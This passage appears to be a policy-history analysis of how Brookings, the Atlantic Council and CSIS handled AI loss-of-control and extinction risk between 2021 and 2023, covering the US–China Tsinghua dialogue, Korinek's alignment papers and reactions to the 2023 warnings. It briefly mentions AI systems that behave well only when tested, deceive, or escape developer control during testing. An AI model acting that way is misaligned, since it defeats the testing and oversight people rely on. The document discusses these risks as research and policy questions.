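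In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why such gaps matter. He argued that a subject comes up for decision when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. These conditions develop separately and seldom coincide. When they do, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. The pandemic warning system met all three conditions in May 2021, while loss of control of AI arguably met none.

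Under Kingdon's theory, though, researchers who wait for the window to open are likely to be too late, because proposals take years to refine. A think tank that took the theory seriously would want some of its staff to work on subjects that officials were not yet asking about.

The obstacles to addressing loss of control were also smaller than they look. The ethics framework had no regulator behind it and no agreed metrics, so the commissioners requested a study. They could have requested one on loss of control in almost the same words.

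In July 2021 Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*. They asked the government to help organisations share information about AI accidents, fund safety research and expand its capacity to test AI systems. Most of their examples were ordinary malfunctions, not extinction scenarios. But their recommendations took the same practical form as the commission's, and they started from the idea that an AI system could do serious damage without anyone intending it.

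At least one of the commission's legislators was open to considering catastrophic risk. In 2022 Portman and the Democratic senator Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed that December within another defence bill. It required the government to assess risks of global disaster or human extinction, including those from emerging technologies. Portman may have changed his mind after the commission finished its work, but it seems at least as likely that nobody on the commission had asked him about catastrophic risk.

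### What official Washington was asking

The commissioners' concerns were common. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its own report in March 2021, two months before theirs. Congress had set up the NSCAI in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair.

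In the letter that opens the NSCAI's *Final Report*, Schmidt and Work warned that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an equal in many areas of AI and wrote that America must win the competition. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025, and called for a technology council in the White House and an academy to train digital staff for the government. They asked for $40 billion for AI research, which they called "a modest down payment", and suggested that bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States might take $35 billion.

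The dangers in the letter all involve people misusing AI. Schmidt and Work describe foreign states that spread disinformation, criminals who automate cyberattacks, terrorists who arm commercial drones, and the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression. They don't mention loss of control. In the body of the report, the commission does address human control over one type of decision, the use of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Washington affirm that only people may authorise their use and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

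Schmidt and Work anticipated the technology's development better than the Atlantic Council's commissioners did. They wrote that the most advanced research needed rapidly growing amounts of data and computing power, and they feared that only a few large companies and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. This describes the next five years fairly well. It also describes the situation that most worries people about frontier AI, in which a handful of developers race to build very powerful systems.

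Schmidt and Work also quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and that by the time they know enough it is often too late. They used it to argue for spending heavily on AI before its limits were clear. The remark equally supports studying loss of control while AI systems are still weak, but they did not make that argument in the letter.

The report is roughly what one would expect if the Atlantic Council took its questions from official Washington, but officials got many of their questions from commissions like these. Schmidt, Goodman and Carlson were technology executives telling Congress what it ought to worry about. A think tank with enough standing to recruit four members of Congress can put a new subject in front of them, so it can't fairly attribute all its choices to its audience.

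### The Council's technology staff

The people who worked on technology at the Council came mostly from government, security and the study of disinformation. Graham Brookie, who led the Digital Forensic Research Lab, had worked at the National Security Council under President Obama. Trey Herr, who led the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, had worked on security policy at Microsoft. Mathew Burrows, the Council's main specialist in foresight (the study of possible futures), had helped write long-range forecasts for the American intelligence agencies.

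Burrows was also lead author on a paper with Finland's foreign ministry about how changes in technology and work affect geopolitics. The Embassy of Finland's *Finland and Atlantic Council convene experts to chart a safe course* describes a discussion of its findings with Anne Neuberger, a White House deputy national security adviser, and the Finnish ministry's most senior civil servant. This was an impressive audience for a think-tank paper, made up of people who worked on relations between states.

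Bray had worked on bioterrorism preparedness at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the 2001 anthrax attacks, and later became chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission. His career makes the commission's chapter on health harder to interpret. It may be there because officials were preoccupied with COVID-19, or because Bray, the director, knew a lot about outbreaks. Probably both mattered, and the report can't show which mattered more.

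These careers all involve looking for adversaries, which may explain the gap better than a lack of technical skill does. Disinformation investigators try to find out who is behind a set of fake accounts, and specialists in cybersecurity and bioterrorism spend much of their time finding an attacker and stopping the next one. Loss of control has no attacker, so people who have spent twenty years looking for adversaries could easily miss it.

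There is some evidence that Bray came to reject the most alarming claims. In September 2025 he gave a House subcommittee a written statement (Bray 2025) whose attachments included the commission's full report and an article from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology Are Not Harbingers of Doom*. By then he evidently knew the argument about doom and disagreed with it. But this was four years after the report, so it is weak evidence that the commissioners had considered and rejected the argument in 2021.

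### The case for relevance and its cost

The commission's way of writing recommendations has much in its favor. An official can act on a request that names an agency and a law, but not on general alarm. Having to decide who should receive a request also makes authors think harder about what they want. The phrase about "emergent behaviors," by contrast, names a real concern, but nobody in government could have known what to do about it.

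It was also reasonable to think that officials had more urgent work in 2021. They could reduce the risk of another SolarWinds attack with existing tools, but almost nobody could say with confidence what the government should do about a hypothetical future AI. A think tank gets a limited number of meetings with senators, and the Council's staff could have done some good by using them to discuss software security. Elected politicians also have a better claim than think-tank researchers to decide which problems the country should deal with first.

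The Council continued to use the commission format. By March 2023 its Global Tech Security Commission had ten honorary co-chairs, again including Warner, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top foreign policy lawmakers bolster support for Global Tech Security Commission* (2023). This commission aimed to develop a strategy to protect freedom by getting countries to adopt "trusted technology". The Council used a commission again in 2026, for AI.

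Authors who write only for existing agencies start to treat the government's current powers as the limits of the problem. In 2021 no federal body had the job of testing the most capable AI models for dangerous behaviour, so there was no agency to receive a recommendation about such testing. The United States announced an AI Safety Institute to do this work in November 2023. Somebody had to propose such a body before it existed, and researchers writing only for existing agencies are unlikely to do so.

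Medvetz also sees harm to public debate. He argues that as think tanks became the normal source of policy advice, more independent scholars lost influence because politicians and journalists could get expertise from think tanks in a more convenient form. In 2021 the people who had thought most about loss of control were mainly academics and researchers at small institutes and AI companies. Their work was often speculative and hard to read, and it seldom ended with a request to a congressional committee. A generalist think tank could have turned some of it into recommendations that officials could use, which is a large part of what think tanks are for.

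## Brookings work on extreme AI risk before and during 2023

Some people at Brookings worked on extreme AI risk before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. China and defence specialists held private talks with Chinese counterparts about military AI, and an economist on a fellowship wrote about humanity losing control of AI. The director of Brookings's AI initiative was well enough regarded on safety that four AI companies hired him in October 2023 to run their joint safety body. Any explanation of Brookings's framing has to account for these exceptions.

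### The talks with Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua University held a session on AI governance at its World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chairs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, about a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled this in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020.

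The talks stayed confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each published an account in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. John Allen, then president of Brookings, had helped lead the talks from the start. They were already nine months old when his book *Turning Point* came out, but Brookings's publications that summer did not reveal them.

The agenda had four parts. The teams discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how human oversight could prevent unintended escalation. They also asked whether some data should be off limits for training weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, since corrupted data could make a system mistake civilians for soldiers. Finally, they discussed what the two countries could do to build international norms.

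Allen reported a shared concern that machine-learning systems "often behave and fail in ways that are unexpected or poorly understood". This concern is closer to the alignment problem than anything in his 2018 report with Darrell West. Both sides agreed on modest remedies: more testing, human oversight, respect for the laws of war, and further talks. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy.

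In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* proposed an agreement that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, which neither essay had proposed. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center, wrote it with Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who led the American team. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle seven months later.

The order of events fits Brookings's claim to have influenced the two presidents, but others had the same idea. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended it in 2021, and Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, suggested it in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) as a meaningful symbol that would require little of either side.

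Hass and Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, had also proposed it in January 2024, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. They recommended it as an early win for the official talks that Biden and Xi had just agreed to hold. They complained that "AI" in such talks could mean anything from face-swapping apps to "a potential robot apocalypse", and urged officials to set aside "nebulous concerns". The roadmap shouldn't be counted as a result of the Tsinghua dialogue, which it doesn't mention. It does show how trying to be relevant to policy can lead authors to write about catastrophic risk, because Webster and Hass picked the part of the problem that two presidents could address in a sentence.

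The dialogue's other main product was a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. The teams had found early on that they lacked shared definitions. For the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", they compared the definitions each government already used and did not try to write common ones.

### How competition led to work on catastrophe

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, told the webinar that it grew out of fear of an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, had convinced many people that AI was improving fast, and people in both Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. In such a race each state invests because its rival does, without knowing what the rival intends, and the build-up can end in a war that neither wanted. Allen described this as a security dilemma, the international relations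 term for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe.

Meserole added a danger particular to AI. If each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI systems fail, and so isn't bothering with safeguards, each has a reason to cut corners to keep up. In the early rounds, the teams therefore exchanged memos on how AI can fail. He thought these memos were among the most useful things they did, because they undercut the argument that the other side was reckless and that caution was therefore pointless. But the memos could directly reassure only their readers, who didn't decide how quickly either army adopted AI.

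For the talks, Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios about accidents with AI-enabled weapons. Some of the scenarios involved nuclear use. She took care not to reveal which country had caused each accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

Suppose a naval drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires. The other country's commanders can't tell whether the shot was ordered or a malfunction, and their own software recommends a response within seconds. If officers on both sides follow such recommendations, the two countries could be close to nuclear war before anyone establishes that the first shot was a mistake.

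A defence specialist can take this danger seriously without believing any forecast about superintelligence. It involves familiar problems, in which a weapon malfunctions, a rival misreads the malfunction and there is too little time to think. Focusing on great-power competition therefore doesn't have to draw attention away from catastrophic risk. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the participants in the Tsinghua talks both started from the rivalry between the United States and China. The Commission mostly recommended that the United States move faster, while the participants in the talks recommended that the two countries explain themselves to each other.

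For a long time the dialogue dealt with machines that people had chosen to put in charge. This was still largely true in January 2025, when the webinar turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Schneider described the existential risk as AGI replacing human judgement about whether to start or escalate a war. She argued that whether leaders believe a system is AGI matters more than whether it is, because that belief would make them willing to delegate such decisions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and Xiao said that experts in China disagreed fiercely about this.

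Members of the dialogue eventually wrote about loss of control itself. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, warned that military AI might threaten the survival of the human species. In a reply published with her paper, Kahl called for the two countries to cooperate on "catastrophic 'loss of control' scenarios" involving frontier models. His first example, terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, is misuse rather than loss of control. But he also wrote, about six years after the dialogue's first meeting, that both countries had an interest in keeping AGI or superintelligence aligned and under human control.

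### Korinek's proposal for a regulator

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote about the subject earlier. He held a fellowship at Brookings's Center on Regulation and Markets, which ran a series on the economics and regulation of AI. In December 2021, Brookings published his *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. It opens with the concern that AI may one day surpass human intelligence and that people may then lose meaningful control over it.

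Korinek proposed a federal agency for advanced AI and compared it to those the United States had created for aviation and nuclear power. The agency would have filled the gap in oversight that West had not addressed on Reddit.

Korinek's paper fits poorly with the theory that the audience determines what think tanks write, because hardly anyone in Congress was asking about loss of control in 2021. But he did tie the problem to the Facebook Files, internal company documents that a whistleblower had leaked that autumn and that senators were already discussing in hearings. His subtitle mentions lessons from the files. He treated Facebook's algorithms as early failures of control, which let him introduce the risk through a problem Congress already knew.

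### Direct and social alignment

The following May, the Center on Regulation and Markets published *Aligned with Whom?*, a working paper that took the argument further. In the paper, written as a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) ask whose goals an AI system should serve. Avital Balwit was then at the University of Oxford.

They start from a standard subject in economics, the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An employer has to find incentives for workers who already have their own goals. With AI, the principal has to give the agent its goals. She must work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. Any of these steps can go wrong.

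A system has **direct alignment** if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has **social alignment** if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network. The system succeeds but also makes users much more politically polarised, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. The system is directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned because it harms people without their consent.

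In another version of the example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and the damage are the same, but direct alignment has now failed too, because Mark gave the system a goal narrower than what he wanted. An engineer might help this Mark specify a better goal, but the first Mark already has what he asked for, so changing his behaviour would take a law, a tax or pressure from other people.

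This polarisation is an externality, the economists' term for an effect on people who have not agreed to it and receive no compensation. A socially aligned system can still have externalities. Korinek and Balwit would accept a system that displaces some workers if society judged the benefits to be worth it.

But society often has no single judgement. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so voting gives no consistent ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under certain conditions, the only way to combine people's rankings without such problems is to let one person decide everything.

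Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, which ranks options only where people broadly agree. Suppose nearly everyone prefers an informative news feed (A) to both an inflammatory one (B) and none at all (C), but people disagree about whether B is better than C. A system that chooses B when A is available is socially misaligned. If only B and C are available, the ordering doesn't rank them, and people have to choose between them through politics.

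The larger a group is, the less its members will agree on. Korinek and Balwit expect nearly all of humanity to agree on only a few things, including basic safety measures to avoid human extinction and keeping humans involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons. The Tsinghua dialogue, in another part of Brookings, was working towards something close to the second.

Their main policy conclusion is that society should impose some rules directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who run them. For example, it is easier to test a lending algorithm for bias than to establish whether individual loan officers are biased. Such rules work less well in the most worrying cases. A rule for an AI system is another goal that somebody has to convey and the system has to carry out, so it can fail in the same ways as the operator's instructions. A regulator can catch some failures by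 testing, but not those of a system that behaves well only when tested, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The paper also leaves out most of the technical work of making a system do as it is told, and it mentions human extinction only in a phrase.

Still, Korinek and Balwit connect the present harms that Brookings usually wrote about with catastrophic risk. Another of their examples is a hiring program that discriminates by race even though its developer tried to prevent this. They treat it as a failure of direct alignment, and they expect such failures to matter more as people delegate higher-stakes decisions to AI and become less able to check them. They ask how we will align far more powerful systems if we can't align today's. West had contrasted "real problems" such as bias with fears about machines with minds of their own, but Korinek and Balwit treat bias as an early and fairly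 mild case of the same alignment problem that more powerful systems could pose.

The argument gave Brookings's many specialists in bias a way to approach frontier risk without leaving their own field, though lessons from hiring software may not carry over to systems that can plan and deceive.

There is no clear sign that they or other Brookings units took it up. Hass, Kahl and Webster, who wrote for the Foreign Policy side of Brookings, did not use the distinction between direct and social alignment when they discussed the risks of advanced AI in early 2024. The visible follow-up came from Korinek himself. In September 2023 he moderated an event on frontier AI (Brookings, 2023) with Ted Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, and introduced the subject as how to control increasingly advanced systems. A few months later he and Markus Anderljung argued for stronger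 oversight of the most advanced models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), but it appeared in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security.

### Meserole's departure

On 25 October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum named Meserole its first executive director, Reuters (2023) reported. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the forum that July to work on the safety of the most capable models. The same day as Meserole's appointment, the companies announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, with contributions from several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

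Until then Meserole had directed Brookings's AI initiative and been a fellow in its Foreign Policy programme. His earlier research was on AI and security, particularly stopping the spread of digital authoritarianism, according to CNAS's *Dr. Chris Meserole*, a profile from his time as the initiative's deputy director. His clearest contribution on dangerous AI was probably the Tsinghua dialogue, where much of the early writing was in private memos.

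The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* credits him with extensive work on protecting large AI systems against accidents and misuse. As his new employer, the Forum had reason to stress the experience most relevant to the job, so the profile may exaggerate how central this subject had been to his work. It also says the Brookings initiative supported research on bias and discrimination, global inequality and democratic legitimacy. The initiative's policy director, Jessica Brandt, who has also since left, worked on disinformation and foreign interference. The initiative therefore seems to have kept mainly to present harms, even with a director whom the leading AI companies trusted on safety.

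His departure came at a bad time for Brookings. Biden signed an executive order on AI five days later, and the British government held its AI Safety Summit the following week. Brookings did not announce his successor, Elham Tabassi, until 30 January 2025, fifteen months after his move. Somebody may have run the initiative in the meantime, but it had no permanent director while governments were making their first policies on frontier AI.

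Tabassi knew more about testing AI systems than most people in Washington because of her background at NIST. But she joined the Global Economy and Development programme rather than Foreign Policy. Her research focuses on "preparing people and society for the AI-driven future", according to Brookings' *Elham Tabassi*. That description could cover work on frontier risk, schools or jobs.

### Freedom to publish and support from the institution

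Brookings states in its publications that each represents only its author's views. Korinek's case suggests that scholars really were free to publish their own views there. A year before ChatGPT, he wrote on the Brookings website about humanity losing control of AI, and he then published on alignment through one of its centres. If Brookings had considered the subject too speculative or embarrassing, it could easily have stopped him.

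But an institution needs little money or staff to let its scholars publish freely. To make a subject a priority, it has to provide both, and replace the people who leave. The Tsinghua dialogue had this kind of support. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it, a Chinese partner expected the next meeting, and it continued after Allen's presidency ended and Meserole left. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Korinek's work on alignment, by contrast, seems to have depended on him personally.

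The dialogue's outside funding makes it hard to tell whose priority it was. Kahl said at the webinar that the dialogue would not have been possible without Minderoo. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, traced the dialogue's origins to his conversations about an AI arms race, which he considered far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Brookings must also have wanted the project, and its president spent his own time on it.

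Brookings did not need to hire a machine-learning researcher to do this work. Korinek came to alignment through the economics of delegation, and Allen came to AI accidents through the laws of war and the history of arms control. Staff backgrounds therefore seem to be a better explanation of how Brookings scholars approached extreme risk than of whether they could. West, a political scientist, could have approached it through his field's long study of how elected politicians keep control of officials who know more than they do.

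## How both institutions answered the extinction warnings of 2023

In December 2021, Anton Korinek was almost the only person at Brookings writing about people losing control of AI. Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 made that fear a common news topic. Scholars at Brookings and the Atlantic Council published a good deal on AI over the rest of the year, but most kept to subjects they already worked on.

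### The two warnings

The first warning was an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

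The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* raised concerns about both present harms and loss of control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its footnotes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

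By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter. Tech Policy Press reported that the institute had to remove some signatures over doubts about their authenticity. The total eventually passed 31,000.

The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published the second warning, a single sentence, on 30 May. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than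 350 names that day.

The organisers kept the text short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared that concern, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Because the May statement proposes no policy, a think-tank scholar could answer it only by discussing whether the risk was real and how much it mattered, whereas they could answer the March letter by arguing against a pause.

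### What Brookings published

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By February 2023 Alex Engler, a data scientist at Brookings, had written *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, which dealt with rules for commercial and malicious use.

Brookings replied directly to the pause letter in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. People can object to a moratorium whatever their view of the danger. Someone badly frightened of advanced AI could still think that a six-month pause would be unenforceable, or would mainly help whoever ignored it.

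On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Brookings published Darrell West's account, *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), the next day. West found widespread agreement about disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy and job losses, and expected a "tsunami of disinformation" in the 2024 elections. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although Senator Richard Blumenthal had raised the subject at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

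Altman also asked the senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a line that opens Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Under such a scheme, officials would examine a powerful general model before anyone had put it to a particular use. West discussed licensing as a way to handle "high-risk AI applications", and compared it with licences to drive, hunt or fish. That proposal would base licensing on how a model is used rather than on what it can do.

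But West had changed his mind about regulators. On Reddit in 2020, he had favored leaving oversight to whichever agency covered each use. Now he thought it might be time for a new agency with technical expertise, and warned that separate rules for each sector would produce a "Tower of Babel". He seems to have recognized what general-purpose systems meant for the design of government, which is his own field, but his list of harms had changed little since 2018.

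Other Brookings scholars responded similarly. Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI* (2023), also about the hearing, covers bias, misinformation, security and privacy, and argues that the United States needs rules at home if it wants to lead abroad. In a Brookings collection the following week, Nicol Turner Lee suggested that regulation could start with good consumer disclosures. A July event on generative AI and geopolitics began with the question of why Chinese companies had done so poorly at building large general models (Brookings, 2023).

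The clearest exception was the September event where Korinek interviewed Representative Ted Lieu about frontier AI. Its announcement cited a "growing chorus of experts" worried about advanced systems, and the opening speaker hoped to "get ahead of the risks", according to the Brookings transcript.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October gave everyone else an obvious reason to discuss the subject. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training models that might endanger national security or critical infrastructure, and to share their safety test results. Fourteen contributors assessed the order in Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* Turner Lee wrote about civil rights, Aaron Klein about bank regulators, Mark Muro about regional economies, Joseph Keller about energy use and West about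 election disinformation. Only Korinek wrote of "safety risks from frontier AI systems", and he said the order would let him "sleep a little better tonight".

Three others discussed the reporting requirement mainly as a question of law. Tom Wheeler thought it was the most consequential part of the order. John Villasenor objected that it stretched the Defense Production Act well beyond its purpose. He also argued that a government list of who held powerful models and where the big computing clusters were would greatly help foreign hackers. That security objection is serious, and people who fear catastrophe have their own reasons to worry about stolen models.

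Mark MacCarthy came closest to giving a reason for leaving frontier risk aside. He was glad the order created no AI regulator, because he thought advanced AI does good or harm only once people put it to a specific use. If that is right, existing agencies can divide the work, leaving little for a specialist in frontier models. But that view is the point in dispute, since a model that escaped its developer's control during testing would do its damage before it had any application. MacCarthy's only argument against that possibility was that researchers had known his view to be true for years.

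Brookings had asked its scholars in the 2018 Blueprint series what AI meant for their own fields. Its collection on the executive order reads like a quick repeat of that exercise, with the same result, even though the order had a section on the most capable models.

### What the Atlantic Council published

On 15 June, the day after the European Parliament voted on the EU's AI Act, Atlantic Council experts explained the law and what it would mean for the rest of the world. Two weeks later the Council published a primer for policymakers by Philip Frana, a professor at James Madison University. In its summary, the Council wrote that the "crucial truth" behind the hype and fear is that "AI is designed to augment human intelligence, not replace it".

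This dismissal is weak because the alignment problem is about systems that don't do what their designers intended, so the designers' intentions can't settle it. The claim is also a doubtful description of those intentions. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company aims to build highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists ten items between 18 August and 2 November. They include a memo on AI in joint military operations, advice on data for federal agencies, a fellow's podcast interview about China's AI industry and a discussion of cybersecurity. No title or summary mentions catastrophic risk from AI itself. However, the page omits Frana's primer and the discussion of the EU law, so it is a poor basis for counting.

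One entry notes that Anna Makanju, a nonresident senior fellow in the Council's Transatlantic Security Initiative, had talked to *Wired* about OpenAI's mission. Makanju was also an OpenAI executive, so she could have told her Council colleagues firsthand why the company's leaders talked about extinction.

Eleven experts responded to the executive order in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* (2023), and none mentioned extinction or loss of control. Rachel Gillum, who also worked at the software company Salesforce, welcomed the order's "focus on immediate-term societal risks". Steven Tiell thought the order contained too little about people's rights, and compared it to software that a company announces but never ships.

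Maia Hamin of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative wrote the most useful entry on frontier AI. The order directed NIST to develop standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hamin saw that these standards and the reporting requirement together could lead to "pre-release testing for highly capable models" without new legislation from Congress. She wanted testers to check how easily attackers could subvert a model and how much the model would help them hack. She also wanted them to test models connected to other software, since a model that can run code or act on its own may be more dangerous than the same model in a chat window. She wondered how the government would manage the risks of powerful AI built to find software flaws.

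Hamin drew these conclusions from cybersecurity, without taking a position on human extinction. Security specialists already know that a product can pass its tests and then fail once someone connects it to something else. The 2021 commissioners had asked for tests of "emergent behaviors" without saying who should run them or what to look for. Hamin could answer both questions partly because the order had just given NIST the job.

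Both collections came out the same week as Britain's AI Safety Summit and treat it as a diplomatic event. Graham Brookie saw the order as a signal from Washington ahead of the summit. At Brookings, Cameron Kerry suggested that AI safety was a theme of the order because the summit was about to start.

The table sorts the most informative items by how they handle extinction or loss of control.

| Date in 2023 | Item | Treatment |
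|---|---|---|
| Spring | Brookings on the proposed pause | Engages with the remedy |
| 17 May | West on the Senate hearing (Brookings) | Ignores |
| May | US leadership and the same hearing (Brookings) | Ignores |
| 29 June | Frana's primer (Atlantic Council) | Dismisses |
| 14 September | Korinek and Lieu on frontier AI (Brookings) | Engages |
| After 30 October | Fourteen views of the executive order (Brookings) | Korinek mentions frontier safety risks; the rest ignore extinction and loss of control |
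| 30 October | Eleven views of the executive order (Atlantic Council) | Hamin engages with testing; all ignore extinction and loss of control |

The order came five months after the one-sentence statement, but none of these 25 contributors quoted the statement. By then, 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023). The staff explanation fits better than the idea that think-tank scholars simply wrote about whatever officials were discussing. Nearly all the contributors wrote about the part of the order closest to their own work, and more of them should have written about extinction risk if they were following officials. However, officials still cared about bias and elections, so scholars who kept to those subjects still had an audience.

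### The comparison with CSIS

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a generalist think tank in Washington, best known for its work on defence and foreign policy. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced his plan for AI legislation there on 21 June 2023. CSIS therefore had much the same audience as Brookings and the Atlantic Council, and its scholars argued openly about extinction.

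Michael Frank, a senior fellow in CSIS's AI centre, argued for starting with the biggest danger in his paper *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. He gave three reasons. Existential risk had caught the attention of both parties, and this agreement would fade if Congress began with more divisive issues. Even a small risk of extinction deserves some effort, and NASA, for example, spends about $150 million a year looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Finally, a legislator who begins with the worst harms is less likely to regulate everything else too heavily. Frank thought the EU had made that mistake by sorting uses of AI into risk classes while doing little about catastrophe.

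The first of these reasons, stated openly, is policy relevance. It led Frank towards extinction risk, although the same norm had arguably kept the Atlantic Council's commissioners away from that subject two years earlier.

Frank supported it with a quotation from West's article on the Senate hearing, about "bipartisan calls for tougher regulation" and the need for stronger guardrails. In West's article, those lines directly follow a list of disinformation, biased decisions, privacy and jobs, and the guardrails are meant for those problems, not existential risk. The quotation is good evidence that both parties were worried about AI, but anyone who read it only in Frank's article would think West had found senators united over the risk of human extinction.

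Frank admitted "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk", and his own suggestions show it. He proposed that large AI companies appoint a chief safety officer, and that staff working on the most advanced systems hold safety certificates like those for handling dangerous germs. He also suggested a technical rule based on Microsoft's limit on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, which had tended to say strange things late in long exchanges. It is hard to see how a limit on chat length would restrain a system capable of ending humanity. Still, he presented the problem to legislators and gave them a starting point.

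In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, who ran the think tank's technology programme, called the idea that AI could cause human extinction "nonsense with no basis in fact". He listed earlier panics, including a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine and the 1970s fear that it could not sustain four billion people. He thought only nuclear weapons had ever posed an existential threat, and that they had led people to expect apocalypse from science. In his view, failures such as the 2008 financial crisis had then destroyed faith that democracies could manage change, and the internet rewarded whoever told the scariest story.

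The record of failed predictions is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it can't prove as much as Lewis wanted, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. People also prevent some disasters by acting on warnings, and Lewis himself credited the dismantling of nuclear arsenals with reducing the one existential risk he accepted. He never examined how a capable system might escape control. He wrote that the question was "not whether they are right, since they are not", and spent the article explaining why people would believe in such a risk.

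Lewis was not defending the victims of present harms either. He called the many norms for responsible AI "unnecessary when not fatuous" and regarded fear of mass unemployment as one more panic. He thought the real problems were how to share the wealth and leisure that AI would create and how to ease people into new jobs.

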